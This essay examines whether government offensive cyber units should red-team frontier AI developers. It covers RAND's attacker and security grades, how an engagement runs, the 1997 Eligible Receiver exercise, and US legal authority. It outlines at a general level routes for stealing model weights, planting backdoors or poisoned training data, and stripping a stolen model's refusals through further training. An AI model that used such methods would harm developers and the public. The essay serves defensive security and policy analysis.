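# Government offensive cyber units as security testers of private AI developers

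## What it means for a government to test an AI developer's defences

A red team attacks an organisation by agreement, as a real adversary would, to test whether the organisation can prevent, detect and stop the attack. Companies usually hire private red teams or build their own. Since 2023, several published proposals have suggested using government offensive cyber units to test frontier AI developers (companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable general models of their day). The main job of these units is to break into foreign networks. Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) and Cyber Command do this for the United States, and parts of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, do it for Britain. A unit would attack a developer with the company's consent, then tell the company how a hostile state could have got in.

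### What a hostile state would want

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its job well. Anyone who copies the file has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that a thief avoids the expense of training and has to pay only to run the model, which costs far less. It gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words, about four to every three words) to run a model. Both models are long out of date, but the difference in scale between the two costs still matters.

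Stealing a model also lets the thief escape its safeguards. In an interview published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND study's first author, pointed out that a developer can monitor how customers use its model only while the model runs on the developer's machines, and that a little further training can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. He argued that a stolen model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one comes out. He accepted in part that newer models make a stolen one less useful for economic competition, though he thought that even there the theft might save the thief years.

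Theft is the better-studied danger, but a state might prefer to alter a model or sabotage the development of the next one. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) observe in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard from a non-profit task force, that states have strong incentives either to acquire the most advanced models or to stop rivals from having them. An attacker could add malicious examples to the training data or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the attacker gives the right trigger. They are mainly concerned about a developer close to automating its own AI research, where a compromised model could sabotage that research. They also concede that the best methods for detecting malicious data are inadequate against a sophisticated adversary. RAND's 2024 study covered theft but not tampering, so a developer that tests itself only against RAND's list of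 attacks will learn little about its exposure to sabotage.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's method to know-how, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. A spy can learn some of these techniques from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A serious attacker will therefore target a developer's employees as well as its servers, and a tester imitating that attacker must do the same.

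### Three activities that share a name

News reports about governments "testing AI" or "red-teaming AI" may mean any of three things.

Officials most often test what a model can do. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the model scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, in which a model has to write working attacks for 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software. The assessment covered the model's skill at hacking, not Moonshot's own defences. The NSA's testing of AI models in 2026 also concerns what models can do.

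An agency may also use a developer's model to look for security holes in the agency's own networks before an enemy finds them, in which case the developer is only a supplier.

Testers who attack the developer, rather than evaluate its model, target the company's network, buildings and staff and try to steal or corrupt the model. Nevo made the same distinction in his interview, complaining mildly that AI researchers had begun to use "red-teaming" for evaluations of capability. The confusion matters in practice because a government can know in detail how dangerous a model is and have no idea how easily someone could steal it.

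### How an engagement runs

The work begins with an agreement in which someone with the authority to do so permits the attack, and the two sides settle who pays, who will know about the test and who owns the findings. They then write rules of engagement, which state what the red team may attack, by what means and when, and who can stop the test. Nevo argued for permissive rules that let testers try physical break-ins and approach employees, within moral limits. He also wanted the security staff not to be told, since defenders who know that an attack is coming will naturally catch it.

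Any rules for a test will exclude some attacks that a real enemy could use. An AI developer cannot consent to an attack on its suppliers, so a test will often have to leave out the route that a state would find most attractive. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, the attackers hid a backdoor in a software supplier's updates, and about 18,000 organisations installed it. The attackers, whom Nevo identified as a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service, then singled out more than 200 of those organisations and went undetected for about 14 months.

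The team then tries to get in, perhaps by sending a deceptive email, exploiting a flaw in a server that faces the internet, or leaving a doctored cable in the office. Nevo mentioned a $180 cable that gives an attacker remote control of the computer it is plugged into. The two sides can instead agree on an assumed-breach test, in which the company hands over initial access and the team shows what it could do from there. This saves time and also covers the risk that an employee turns against the company. Nevo calculated that if 50 people can read the weights and the company is 98 per cent sure that each is trustworthy, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is only a little over one in three, assuming the risks are independent.

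Once inside, the team moves through the network, using passwords and permissions collected on one machine to get into the next while trying not to set off alarms. It should have a specific objective. To test defences against theft, the team might have to reach the weights and show a way to get them out, using a dummy file of the same size. To test defences against tampering, it might place a harmless mark in the training data and see whether anyone notices.

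Getting a model's weights out can be harder than reaching them. RAND suggested limiting each approved researcher to one gigabyte of output a month from the machines that hold the weights. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 80 years to extract a one-terabyte model. RAND also advised developers to assume that the useful part of a model is a tenth of its nominal size or less, which would cut the time to about eight years. A sensible red team would look for a forgotten second copy outside the limit, or for a way to impersonate the people who can authorise a transfer. RAND also recommended working backwards from the server that holds the weights to find any path to the outside.

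Afterwards the team writes a report describing each step of its route, what the defenders saw and when. The company fixes the weaknesses, and the team attacks again to check that the fixes hold. Nevo had heard companies say that their testers always get in but the defenders always spot them. He gave this little weight, because companies often judge testers on getting in and give them no reason to stay hidden.

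### Grading the attacker

A red team is useful only if it resembles the attacker the company worries about, so it helps to have a scale of attackers. RAND drew up five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand attackers of the same-numbered grade. Others have since adopted the scale. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the three lowest grades to describe fraudsters and criminal gangs, and Thiergart and colleagues define their adversary as OC5.

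| Grade | Typical attacker | Rough size of one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | An individual, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One competent person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | About 10 experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state service, standard operation | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
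| OC5 | Leading state service, top-priority operation | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND treats the grades as points on a continuum. Its experts put a disgruntled employee in the same grade as a ten-person gang because defending against either costs about the same. At the upper end, the leading states can run more than 100 operations a year at OC4, but they run only a handful at OC5. The budgets probably understate what a state can do, because an intelligence service that already has the tools and access pays little extra to use them again.

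Each level adds to the requirements of the levels below it. RAND asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each layer should hold even if everything else fails. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that anyone who tried would probably need help from the national security community. The task force behind the draft standard wants SL5 to be an option for developers by 2028 or 2029.

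Some developers have publicly aimed much lower. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2", which on RAND's scale means withstanding an attack by one competent person with several weeks and $10,000.

### Why use government testers

Nevo argued that there is no good way to establish from first principles that a system is secure, because a single bad line of code can undo every other defence. The best available evidence comes from having very skilled people try to steal the weights, and those people must be comparable to the real attacker. A commercial team of a dozen people working for two months can reasonably imitate an OC3 attacker but is nowhere near OC5, and Nevo said that literal simulation becomes implausible at the highest levels.

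To close that gap, a government unit would rely on capabilities it already has rather than on scale, since no agency is going to spend a billion dollars and several years on a rehearsal. It may hold zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not know about and so has not fixed, along with the tools to exploit them and staff who have run such operations against real targets. Of the 38 methods of attack that RAND examined, its experts thought eight were probably out of reach for OC3 and below but feasible for states. Hostile states also maintain their own supply of zero-days. Nevo described Chinese rules that oblige any researcher or organisation with a presence in the country to report newly found flaws to the government, which passes them to its offensive units.

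The public also knows little about these operations. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-grade state attacks they knew of had never become public. A commercial team that learns from the public record is therefore mostly imitating attacks that were caught. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about what the lower grades can do but disagreed about OC4 and OC5, as one might expect if few of them had seen an operation at those levels first-hand.

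Nevo proposed a cheaper alternative, in which an ordinary red team is given stolen credentials, a description of the security system, and perhaps three cards that each say "I overcome this system" in place of a zero-day. If the team succeeds, the company is not allowed to object that a real attacker would have lacked this help. This seems a good idea, and a company can learn a lot from it without involving intelligence services. But somebody has to decide whether three cards or thirty is realistic, and the people best placed to know work for those services. Playing a card also leaves no trace in the logs, so the test can show what an attacker could reach after breaking through a barrier, but not whether the defenders would have noticed a real exploit.

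RAND did not call for government red teams. For SL4 it asked for an outside team with a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services, which a private firm might supply. The study covered what companies should do for themselves and set government action aside, so little can be inferred from the omission. Its experts also disagreed about how much protection is possible. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the second group is right, a state-grade test would mostly confirm that the state can get in, although it might still show how long the defenders took to notice.

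On balance, the argument for government testers applies mainly to OC4 and OC5. A developer that a ten-person gang could rob does not need the NSA to discover that weakness. Once a developer can withstand such gangs, it must choose between testing by a government unit and testing by others who imitate one, and it cannot check how accurate the imitation is.

Such testing faces five difficulties. First, the law restricts both unauthorised access to computers and what military and intelligence agencies may do at home, and a company's consent does not obviously settle either matter. Second, the developer would have to trust an agency that specialises in covert access to leave nothing behind. Third, the agency has competing interests, known as equities, in any flaw it finds. It could tell the maker, which would make everyone safer, or keep the flaw for spying on others. Fourth, the agency's findings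 may be secret, and the engineers who have to make the repairs may lack the clearance to read them. Fifth, the agency may hold back its best tools, since each use of a valuable flaw risks exposing it, so a developer could pass the test without having faced the attack it was worried about.

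## Eligible Receiver 97 and the first government red teams

By the mid-1990s, small American military red teams were running mock attacks on the networks of individual Army battalions and Air Force wings, and the NSA's director had heard that the attackers always succeeded. In 1996 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended setting up a red team for independent assessments. Eligible Receiver 97, the exercise that made the practice famous, followed in June 1997. The declassified documents support the claim that the government attacked its own military networks in the exercise, but not the common claim that it also attacked civilian ones. This limits the exercise's value as a precedent for testing private firms.

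### Permission for the attack

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, directed a series of exercises called Eligible Receiver to test the Pentagon's crisis planning. Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan, the director of the NSA, proposed using the 1997 exercise for a real attack on military networks. He spent a year getting permission, according to *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (Kaplan, 2016). The Pentagon's general counsel doubted that anyone could lawfully hack into military computers, even to test them. The NSA's lawyers pointed to National Security Directive 42, a 1990 presidential order that allowed such tests with the written consent of the Secretary of Defense, which William Perry gave.

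General John Shalikashvili, the chairman, then authorised the exercise. Kaplan dates the relevant instruction, number 3510.01, to 16 February 1997, but the briefing slides in the Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* date an instruction with the same number to April 1994. The most likely explanation is that Shalikashvili reissued an older instruction.

Richard Marshall, the NSA lawyer who helped design the exercise, had to approve each step the team took. In an interview for Security Magazine's *Four Days in June*, he recalled having to convince two sets of government lawyers, and later the Attorney General, that the exercise would not bring down the internet, break the law or reveal the NSA's techniques. Hardly anyone else knew about the exercise, so when colleagues in NSA security noticed his odd hours, they opened an espionage investigation into him. They had to keep it going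 for appearances after one of them learned the truth.

The lawyers' one restriction on the attack itself was that the team could use only commercially available equipment and software, perhaps partly to protect the NSA's secret techniques. Kaplan also places the red team in the Information Assurance Directorate, the defensive side of the NSA, where it normally looked for weaknesses in products the Defense Department was thinking of buying. So the best-known government red-team exercise did not use the NSA's secret tools, and as far as the public record shows, it did not use the people whose job was to spy on foreign networks.

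Consent was also unusually simple. The Secretary of Defense had authority over both the NSA and the networks it was going to attack, so a single approval could cover both. An AI developer and an intelligence agency would have to reach an agreement as separate organisations with different interests.

### What the NSA team broke into

Sources disagree on the team's size. Kaplan gives 25 people, *Bracing for guerrilla warfare in cyberspace* gives 35, and officials who spoke to the Washington Times put it at 50 to 75 (Gertz, 1998, *Computer hackers could disable military*). The higher figure might include supporting staff, but neither set of declassified slides gives a number. The team spent about three and a half months studying the military's networks and choosing which computers to attack.

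The main declassified source on the attack is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a set of briefing slides from 1998. According to the slides, the exercise ran from 9 to 13 June 1997. The officials who told Gertz that it lasted two weeks were probably counting the time set aside for it, since Kaplan writes that the planners had allowed two weeks and the team finished in four days. The priority targets were the Defense Logistics Agency, four military commands (Pacific, Space, Transportation and Special Operations) and the National Military Command Center, which would transmit the president's orders in a war.

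The team entered the command centre's network on the first day. Many military computers had no password at all, and others had passwords such as "12345". Two NSA employees went through rubbish bins in the Pentagon and Hawaii looking for more passwords. The hardest target was the server of the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate. A member of the team got the password by telephoning the office and claiming to be from the IT department.

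In most systems the team only left a marker to prove it had been there. In others it intercepted and altered messages, sent false emails, deleted files and reformatted hard drives. The team intercepted one officer's email telling his commander that he no longer trusted his command-and-control systems.

Few of the defenders noticed the attack. Kaplan reports that only one person in the Defense Department responded effectively, a technical officer in a Marine unit who saw a server behaving strangely and took it offline on his own initiative. The FBI joined the search for the attackers, but Gertz's sources said the investigators found only one of several NSA groups. Keith Abernethy, who chose the team's targets, later said the team had used only about 30 per cent of what it had prepared.

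Kaplan writes that the team penetrated "the entire defense establishment's network", which is probably too strong. *Bracing for guerrilla warfare in cyberspace* reports that the team gained full administrative control of 36 of the department's 40,000 networks, and Security Magazine likewise mentions "more than 35". A team that gets into the command centre has little need for the rest, but the smaller figure shows that the exercise measured how well a few important targets could resist an attack, so its results can't establish how secure the department was as a whole.

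The team also found unexpected intruders working from French internet addresses. Kaplan takes them to be foreign spies, and they may have been, but an internet address identifies only the last computer in a chain of connections. The NSA team itself was hiding its location by passing through computers in several countries.

The red team was a few dozen skilled people who worked for about four months with public tools. On RAND's scale, it would fall somewhere between a criminal syndicate (OC3) and a leading state's standard operation (OC4). The team succeeded so easily that no one could tell from the exercise what a state's secret tools would have added. A good private firm might have got in just as fast if the Pentagon had been willing to let one try.

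### The power and telephone attacks were scripted

The Joint Chiefs' slides divide the attack into a first phase against "portions of national infrastructure", marked "Simulated", and a second against defence information systems, marked "Actual".

In the simulated phase, hackers working for North Korea and Iran attacked power systems and the 911 emergency telephone service in eight cities, including Los Angeles and Chicago, and on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. They entered the power systems through SCADA, the equipment that utilities use to control machinery remotely, and overloaded the telephone lines with calls. The planners based the scenario on an assessment of real weaknesses, drawn from public sources. Kaplan describes the phase as a tabletop game, in which the players talk through events without touching any equipment. A defence official similarly told Gertz that the team showed its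 plan to the referees, who agreed that it would have shut down the grid.

Newspapers soon blurred the distinction. The same article by Gertz reported that the hackers had gained access to the systems controlling the grid for the whole country, and Government Executive's *Demo shows hackers could cripple military networks* (1998) repeated his paper's claim that they could have shut the grid down within days. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that the team had proved it could easily disable power, telephones and oil pipelines. The Joint Chiefs' labels are better evidence than any of these reports, and the official in Gertz's article contradicts the claim of access. Much of the record remains secret, so the team may have made a small probe of some private system, but neither set of released slides mentions one.

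The referees may have been right, but they were judging a plan, and no utility's staff had the chance to notice or stop an intrusion. Sobczak (2015) points out in *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* that the utilities were not even involved. The exercise therefore left open whether a private company would agree to let the government attack its systems, and on what terms.

Private networks played a small part in the real attacks. Gertz's sources said the team reached the Pentagon's unclassified network through commercial internet providers and dial-in connections. The team was not testing the providers' security.

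A third part of the exercise became public much later. In *Eligible Receiver 97*, an essay for the National Security Archive (a George Washington University research group that collects declassified documents), Martelle (2018) described mock hostage-takings at satellite tracking stations in Guam and Hawaii and the mock hijacking of a ship. These events tested whether commanders could connect a physical attack with a digital one.

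### Repairs after the exercise

Defense Department slides from about the start of July 1997 show that the NSA had passed about 80 per cent of its list of weaknesses to the Defense Information Systems Agency, which ran many of the military's networks, and expected to finish by 1 August. NSA specialists visited the commands they had attacked, starting with Pacific Command and Special Operations Command on 23 June, ten days after the exercise ended. Technicians were still restoring systems, and Sobczak reports that full restoration took months.

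A private developer would want the same prompt visits but much lower repair costs. Its rules of engagement would presumably forbid deleting files and reformatting drives, though a red team that is not allowed to damage anything cannot fully test how a company recovers from sabotage.

The findings were also edited on their way up the chain of command. Michael Sare, the Navy captain who led the red team, wrote in his draft briefing that his people had cracked the chairman's password. Minihan told him to take the line out, saying there was "no need to piss off a four-star". The omission was small, but red teams with powerful clients face the same temptation to leave out embarrassing findings.

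Minihan also had a reason to welcome alarming results. A few weeks before the exercise, he had asked John Hamre, the incoming deputy secretary of defense, to support a larger budget for information warfare. Hamre distrusted the NSA and had been trying to cut its funds. The briefing on the exercise changed his mind. Sare brought photographs and tape recordings to prove that the weak passwords were real, but an agency that tests others has a stake in the results when it also seeks money to fix the problems it finds.

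### From the exercise to Cyber Command

At the briefing, Hamre asked the generals and colonels who was in charge of fixing the problem, and nobody knew. Within 18 months the Pentagon had created the Joint Task Force–Computer Network Defense to do the job. Martelle traces the task force through several reorganisations under Strategic Command until its successors became part of Cyber Command. He writes that the exercise "led directly" to that command.

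The first part of this story is well supported. The Joint Chiefs' slides list the lack of a structure to coordinate the defence of the department's networks among the lessons of 1997, and the task force filled that gap. In October 1999, the Los Angeles Times called the task force "one result" of the exercise. Its commander at the time, General John Campbell, had given the main briefing on the exercise two years earlier and could have corrected the record.

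Another cause was a series of break-ins that began in February 1998, when intruders used a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system to enter unclassified military computers across the United States and beyond. They collected passwords while American forces were preparing for possible operations in the Gulf, and officials feared that this was the start of a coordinated attack. The Pentagon called the incident Solar Sunrise. On 26 February the FBI served warrants on the attackers, two 16-year-old boys in California, and Israeli police arrested a third suspect in March.

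The Joint Chiefs' slides present Solar Sunrise as confirming what the exercise had found, and list the need for a standing response team among its lessons. The department therefore had a direct warning from its own testers in June 1997 and a real attack in February 1998 before it created the task force that December. Some of the ideas were older than either event. The 1996 task force had recommended a centre for defensive operations, and Martelle himself says that the exercise "accelerated" existing plans for a scale of alert levels for military networks.

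The most defensible conclusion is that Eligible Receiver helped to persuade senior officials and probably led to the task force being set up sooner. Its link to the creation of Cyber Command is much weaker, because more than a decade of other attacks, wars and reorganisations came in between. The sources also need some caution, because Sare, Abernethy and Campbell, who Martelle says all campaigned to have the documents released, naturally remember the exercise as important.

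Other participants and observers remember slower progress. Marshall told Security Magazine that the department had put off some of the lessons "for policy and resource reasons" and that the improvements were incremental. Herb Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, told Sobczak that the military turned to other priorities after a flurry of activity. The National Security Archive's *New documents demonstrate the multi-agency impact of Eligible Receiver 97-1 (ER97-1)* (2021) noted that the department's technical staff was shrinking while the networks it had to defend were expanding, which would have made any repair harder.

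### Certified red teams inside the Defense Department

The planners of 1997 had wanted red teams to return and check the repairs, and in time such testing became routine. The Defense Science Board's *Panel Report on Information Assurance Architecture* (2001) reviewed how far the department had followed the advice of 1996, and part of an annex to the Board's wider study covered red teaming among other subjects. In fiscal year 2004, Pentagon assessment teams, working with the NSA and others, ran full assessments in six military exercises. The teams were supposed to give their results to the people who could fix the problems, compare performance with earlier rounds, and then repeat the process.

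Lin explained that if the red team in an exercise of this kind knocks out the defenders too early, the organisers often restart the exercise and restrict what the team may do, because thousands of other people have come to train for something else. He thought this reasonable, but it means someone who reads only the final report may have no idea how much damage the red team could have done.

The department also set up a certification process for its red teams, involving the NSA and Strategic Command. The Inspector General's *Better Reporting and Certification Processes Can Improve Red Teams' Effectiveness*, from the 2013 report series, found that both organisations had failed to review and analyse team members' proficiency and training. A certificate was therefore weak evidence of a team's skill, which matters to any outside company that might one day rely on such a certificate.

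The inspector general also found that red teams were not effectively reporting weaknesses and intrusions to the organisations they had tested, and that those organisations had not corrected all the weaknesses. The red teams and the organisations belonged to the same department, whose chain of command could order repairs. A government team working for a private developer could not count on that authority, so their agreement would need to specify who must receive the findings, how soon, and whether the team may return to check the repairs.

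## The law on testing private networks, from the 1980s to 2026

Unlike the military commands in Eligible Receiver, a private company must itself consent to an attack on its computers. That consent solves much of the legal problem, but a government team also needs legal authority to do the work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency, has fairly clear authority to help companies protect their networks when they ask. The NSA's authority is much less clear, unless the company runs systems that hold classified information or do military or intelligence work. The safest legal route is probably for an AI developer to ask CISA for a test, and for CISA to borrow the NSA's experts.

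### Authorisation under the hacking law

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and has amended many times. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, makes it a crime to intentionally access practically any computer connected to the internet "without authorization" and obtain information from it. Damaging a computer without authorisation is a separate offence, and damage includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data.

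A company that hires a red team avoids both offences by authorising the work in advance, so the rules of engagement are a legal document as well as a practical one. If the rules allow the team to copy a dummy file but not to touch the training data, a tester who alters the data may be committing a crime. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is entitled to open a file does not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by misusing its contents. That ruling would not protect a tester who accessed a machine outside the agreement.

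The Act also makes an exception for "any lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of an American law enforcement or intelligence agency. The manual of the Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section describes such activity as explicitly excluded from the Act. The exception removes the Act's penalties but does not itself authorize the activity, so the NSA would need authority from another source to attack an American company to see how well it is protected.

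The exception also covers fewer bodies than one might expect. The 2008 version of *Executive Order 12333* (1981), the basic presidential order on intelligence, lists the members of the intelligence community. The list includes the NSA and the intelligence arms of the military services but not Cyber Command or CISA, and CISA is not a law enforcement agency either. A team from Cyber Command or CISA would probably have to rely on the company's authorisation alone. So would a team from GCHQ, because the exception applies only to American agencies.

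### Reading other people's messages

A team that breaks into a network will usually see private messages and records, so three more bodies of law apply. The Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept communications in transit, but normally allows it if one party consents. The Stored Communications Act protects messages and customer records that a service provider holds. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but a search is normally reasonable if someone with the proper authority has freely consented to it.

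These laws restrict a private red team less than a government one. The Fourth Amendment binds only the government and people acting for it. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider share basic customer records (but not message contents) with a private firm, but forbids sharing them with a government body unless an exception applies. A developer that replaces its private testers with the NSA therefore takes on extra legal duties, even if the NSA does exactly the same work.

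The closest official analysis concerns EINSTEIN 2.0, which monitors federal civilian networks for signs of intrusion. The Department of Justice (2009) concluded that the system complied with the Fourth Amendment and both communications statutes, provided that agencies consistently obtained users' consent through log-on banners or user agreements. Later that year, the department's *Reaffirming Use of the EINSTEIN 2.0 Intrusion-Detection System* (2009) confirmed this conclusion and found no conflict with state wiretapping laws. The department also reasoned that, under a related statute, either the sender or the recipient of a message can authorise its disclosure, including by clicking through an approved banner.

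An AI developer could show its staff a consent banner like the one on the DoD Cyber Exchange, a Pentagon website. That banner states that the government intercepts communications on the system for purposes that include penetration testing, and that the user's consent covers any device attached to the system. Employees who see such a notice every time they log on would find it hard to claim later that they expected privacy there.

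The opinions are limited as precedent, though, because they dealt with the government monitoring its own networks and do not bind the courts. State law is also a bigger worry for a private company than for a federal agency. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, generally requires the consent of all parties to a confidential communication before it can be monitored. A federal agency could argue that federal law overrides this rule, but the company that invited the agency in would have a weaker argument.

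### The NSA's defensive remit

The limits on the NSA's defensive work date from a dispute in the 1980s. In 1984 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which gave the agency a leading role in protecting government information well beyond classified secrets. The justification, according to the text at the Reagan Library, was that pieces of information "even if unclassified in isolation" can reveal secrets when combined. Many in Congress and industry did not want a spy agency supervising civilian computers. In response, Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the civilian agency now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology responsible for standards on unclassified federal systems and gave the NSA an advisory role. Later federal laws on information security have kept that division.

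In 1990 the first President Bush rescinded most of the 1984 directive and issued National Security Directive 42, which the NSA's lawyers later relied on for Eligible Receiver. The directive, formally the National Security Council's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (1990), requires the NSA's director to examine "national security systems" and evaluate how vulnerable they are to foreign attack. Such a system must belong to the government or to a contractor or agent working for it, and must either contain classified information or do certain kinds of work, such as intelligence, military command or the operation of weapons.

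The directive says that it gives no authority to run security programmes for any other systems. Even inside the government, the NSA needs the approval of a department's head to examine that department's facilities. Officials withheld about two paragraphs when they released the text in 1992, and those paragraphs may qualify some of this. It would be odd for them to contain a power to test private firms by agreement, since the firms would have to know about it.

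Some of an AI developer's computers may fall within the definition of a national security system. If the company runs a model for the Pentagon on computers that hold classified information, those computers qualify, and the NSA may examine them. The cluster where it trains its commercial models probably doesn't qualify, even if it stores the same weights. The NSA's authority depends on whose secrets or missions a system serves, not on how valuable the system would be to a thief.

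Executive Order 12333 repeats the director's responsibility for national security systems without widening it. The order also allows intelligence agencies to lend equipment, knowledge and expert staff "for use by any department or agency", but that does not include companies. The lending agency's general counsel must approve each loan of staff. Another passage lets intelligence agencies make contracts with private companies "for the provision of goods or services", which a lawyer could stretch to cover a security test. But agencies need that power mainly to buy things, and it is unlikely to give the NSA a new mission.

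The NSA offers some security services to defence contractors, so its lawyers evidently read these texts as allowing voluntary help to companies with a military connection. A developer that sells to the Pentagon would have a better case for direct help than one that does not, though such help falls far short of a full attack on the company's network.

### Borrowing the NSA through CISA

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to "execute the laws" unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The act should not prevent military testers from testing a developer's network by agreement, because they do not arrest anyone or enforce any rule. The risk of violating the act would grow if they started gathering evidence for prosecutors.

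The Pentagon's rules are a more immediate obstacle. Under *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), the NSA certifies the Pentagon's red teams and Cyber Command accredits them to operate across the Pentagon's networks. A team needs explicit authorisation from Cyber Command's commander to work on another organisation's part of those networks. Certification therefore does not give a team the right to enter a company's network.

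Separate rules cover military help for civil authorities. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 5240.01* (2024) says these rules apply even when defence intelligence units provide the help. The rules require the department to consider each request's legality, risk, cost and effect on military readiness. Requests come from civil authorities, so a developer would need a civilian agency to ask on its behalf.

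CISA is the obvious candidate for testing private networks. Its main statute, the U.S. Code's *National cybersecurity and communications integration center*, directs its cyber centre to provide technical assistance and risk management support "upon request" to federal and non-federal bodies. Other provisions cover similar help for narrower groups. *Enhancement of Federal and non-Federal cybersecurity* applies to private owners of critical information systems, and another section applies to owners of critical infrastructure. A developer can rely on the first provision without proving that it owns critical systems or infrastructure.

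The provision does not explicitly authorise CISA to break into a client's network. The agency evidently thinks the provision supports its testing work, because a federal filing links this section of the U.S. Code to the form organisations use to request CISA's assessment services. The statute also provides for outsiders to take part. It puts representatives of the intelligence community in the cyber centre, and it lets private specialists join CISA's incident response teams if the organisation that asked for help agrees.

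A lawful test with NSA staff could begin with a written request from the developer to CISA. CISA would accept it and ask the NSA for people and equipment, and the NSA's general counsel would approve the loan. Each step has some basis in a published text, but no single law covers the whole arrangement, and cautious lawyers at any of the three organisations could stop it. CISA can also refuse, because the statute leaves the decision to help to the "sole and unreviewable discretion" of its director.

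### Whose consent an AI developer would need

Suppose a joint team is going to try to steal a dummy copy of a California developer's newest model. The developer trains its models on rented cloud computers, sells a chatbot to the public and leases its offices. Its chief executive signs a letter authorising the attack.

The letter covers the accounts and software the company controls. It does not cover the cloud host's buildings, staff or management systems, or the equipment the host shares among its customers. Cloud hosts commonly let customers test what they rent and forbid them to attack the rest. A hostile state, however, might bribe one of the host's administrators. If the host refuses to take part, the team can run an assumed-breach test, starting with roughly the access an administrator would have. The team would then learn what a corrupt administrator could steal, but not how hard it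 is to recruit one.

Customer consent is a harder problem, because the chatbot's records may contain customers' medical questions, business plans and love letters. A clause about security testing in the company's privacy policy might count as consent under the communications statutes, but a court could doubt that customers who accepted it had agreed to let the NSA read their conversations. In Stoner v. California (1964), the Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a search of a guest's room, and in Carpenter v. United States (2018) it held that people can have a privacy interest in records a phone company keeps about them. Neither case concerned a security test, but both make it risky for a company to consent on behalf of its customers.

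A test of whether model weights can be stolen does not need real customer conversations. The developer can put the conversation databases off limits, or replace them with invented records, and lose little realism as long as the weights are stored elsewhere.

A company can consent to only some tests of its employees. It can authorise deceptive emails to their work accounts and, with a suitable banner, the reading of their work messages. It cannot consent to an attack on an engineer's own phone, home network or private email, though a hostile state would readily use any of them. The White House order also bars intelligence agencies other than the FBI from physically following Americans inside the United States, with exceptions mainly for the agencies' own staff and contractors. A lawyer could argue that this rule does not apply to a test because it concerns techniques for collecting intelligence,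 but an NSA team would be unwise to rely on that argument to follow an employee home.

The same order allows a tester from an intelligence agency to take a job at the company under a false name if the right people there know. It forbids undisclosed participation in an American organisation only when "appropriate officials" of the organisation do not know about it, so one or two senior people could know who the tester was while the rest of the staff did not. The order also makes an exception for participation under procedures that the Attorney General approves, but the developer would not need it.

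For physical break-ins, the team also needs permission from whoever controls the building. The company can admit testers to its own offices, but the lobby, the loading bay and the data centre may belong to someone else. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test several court buildings, and sheriff's deputies arrested two Coalfire employees inside a courthouse that belonged to the county. Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2020. Government testers might clear up such a misunderstanding faster by showing official identification, but they would still need permission from whoever controls the building.

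### Personal data and evidence of crime

The team will see some personal information even if it carefully avoids customer records. Under the executive order, an intelligence agency may collect, keep or pass on information about "United States persons" only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and most companies incorporated in the country, so the developer is a protected person too. One permitted ground is the consent of "the person concerned". The developer can consent for its own information, but it is unclear whether it can do so for everyone named in its files.

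Another ground covers incidentally obtained information that may indicate a crime. The order requires the heads of intelligence agencies to tell the Attorney General when outsiders may have violated certain federal criminal laws, which the agencies specify in procedures agreed with him. The NSA therefore cannot promise a developer complete confidentiality. If its team discovers that an engineer is selling secrets to a foreign government, the company will probably be glad of the report. Its lawyers will be more worried about what the team might find in the chief executive's email. A private red team generally has no comparable duty to report its client, and some companies might choose one for that reason alone.

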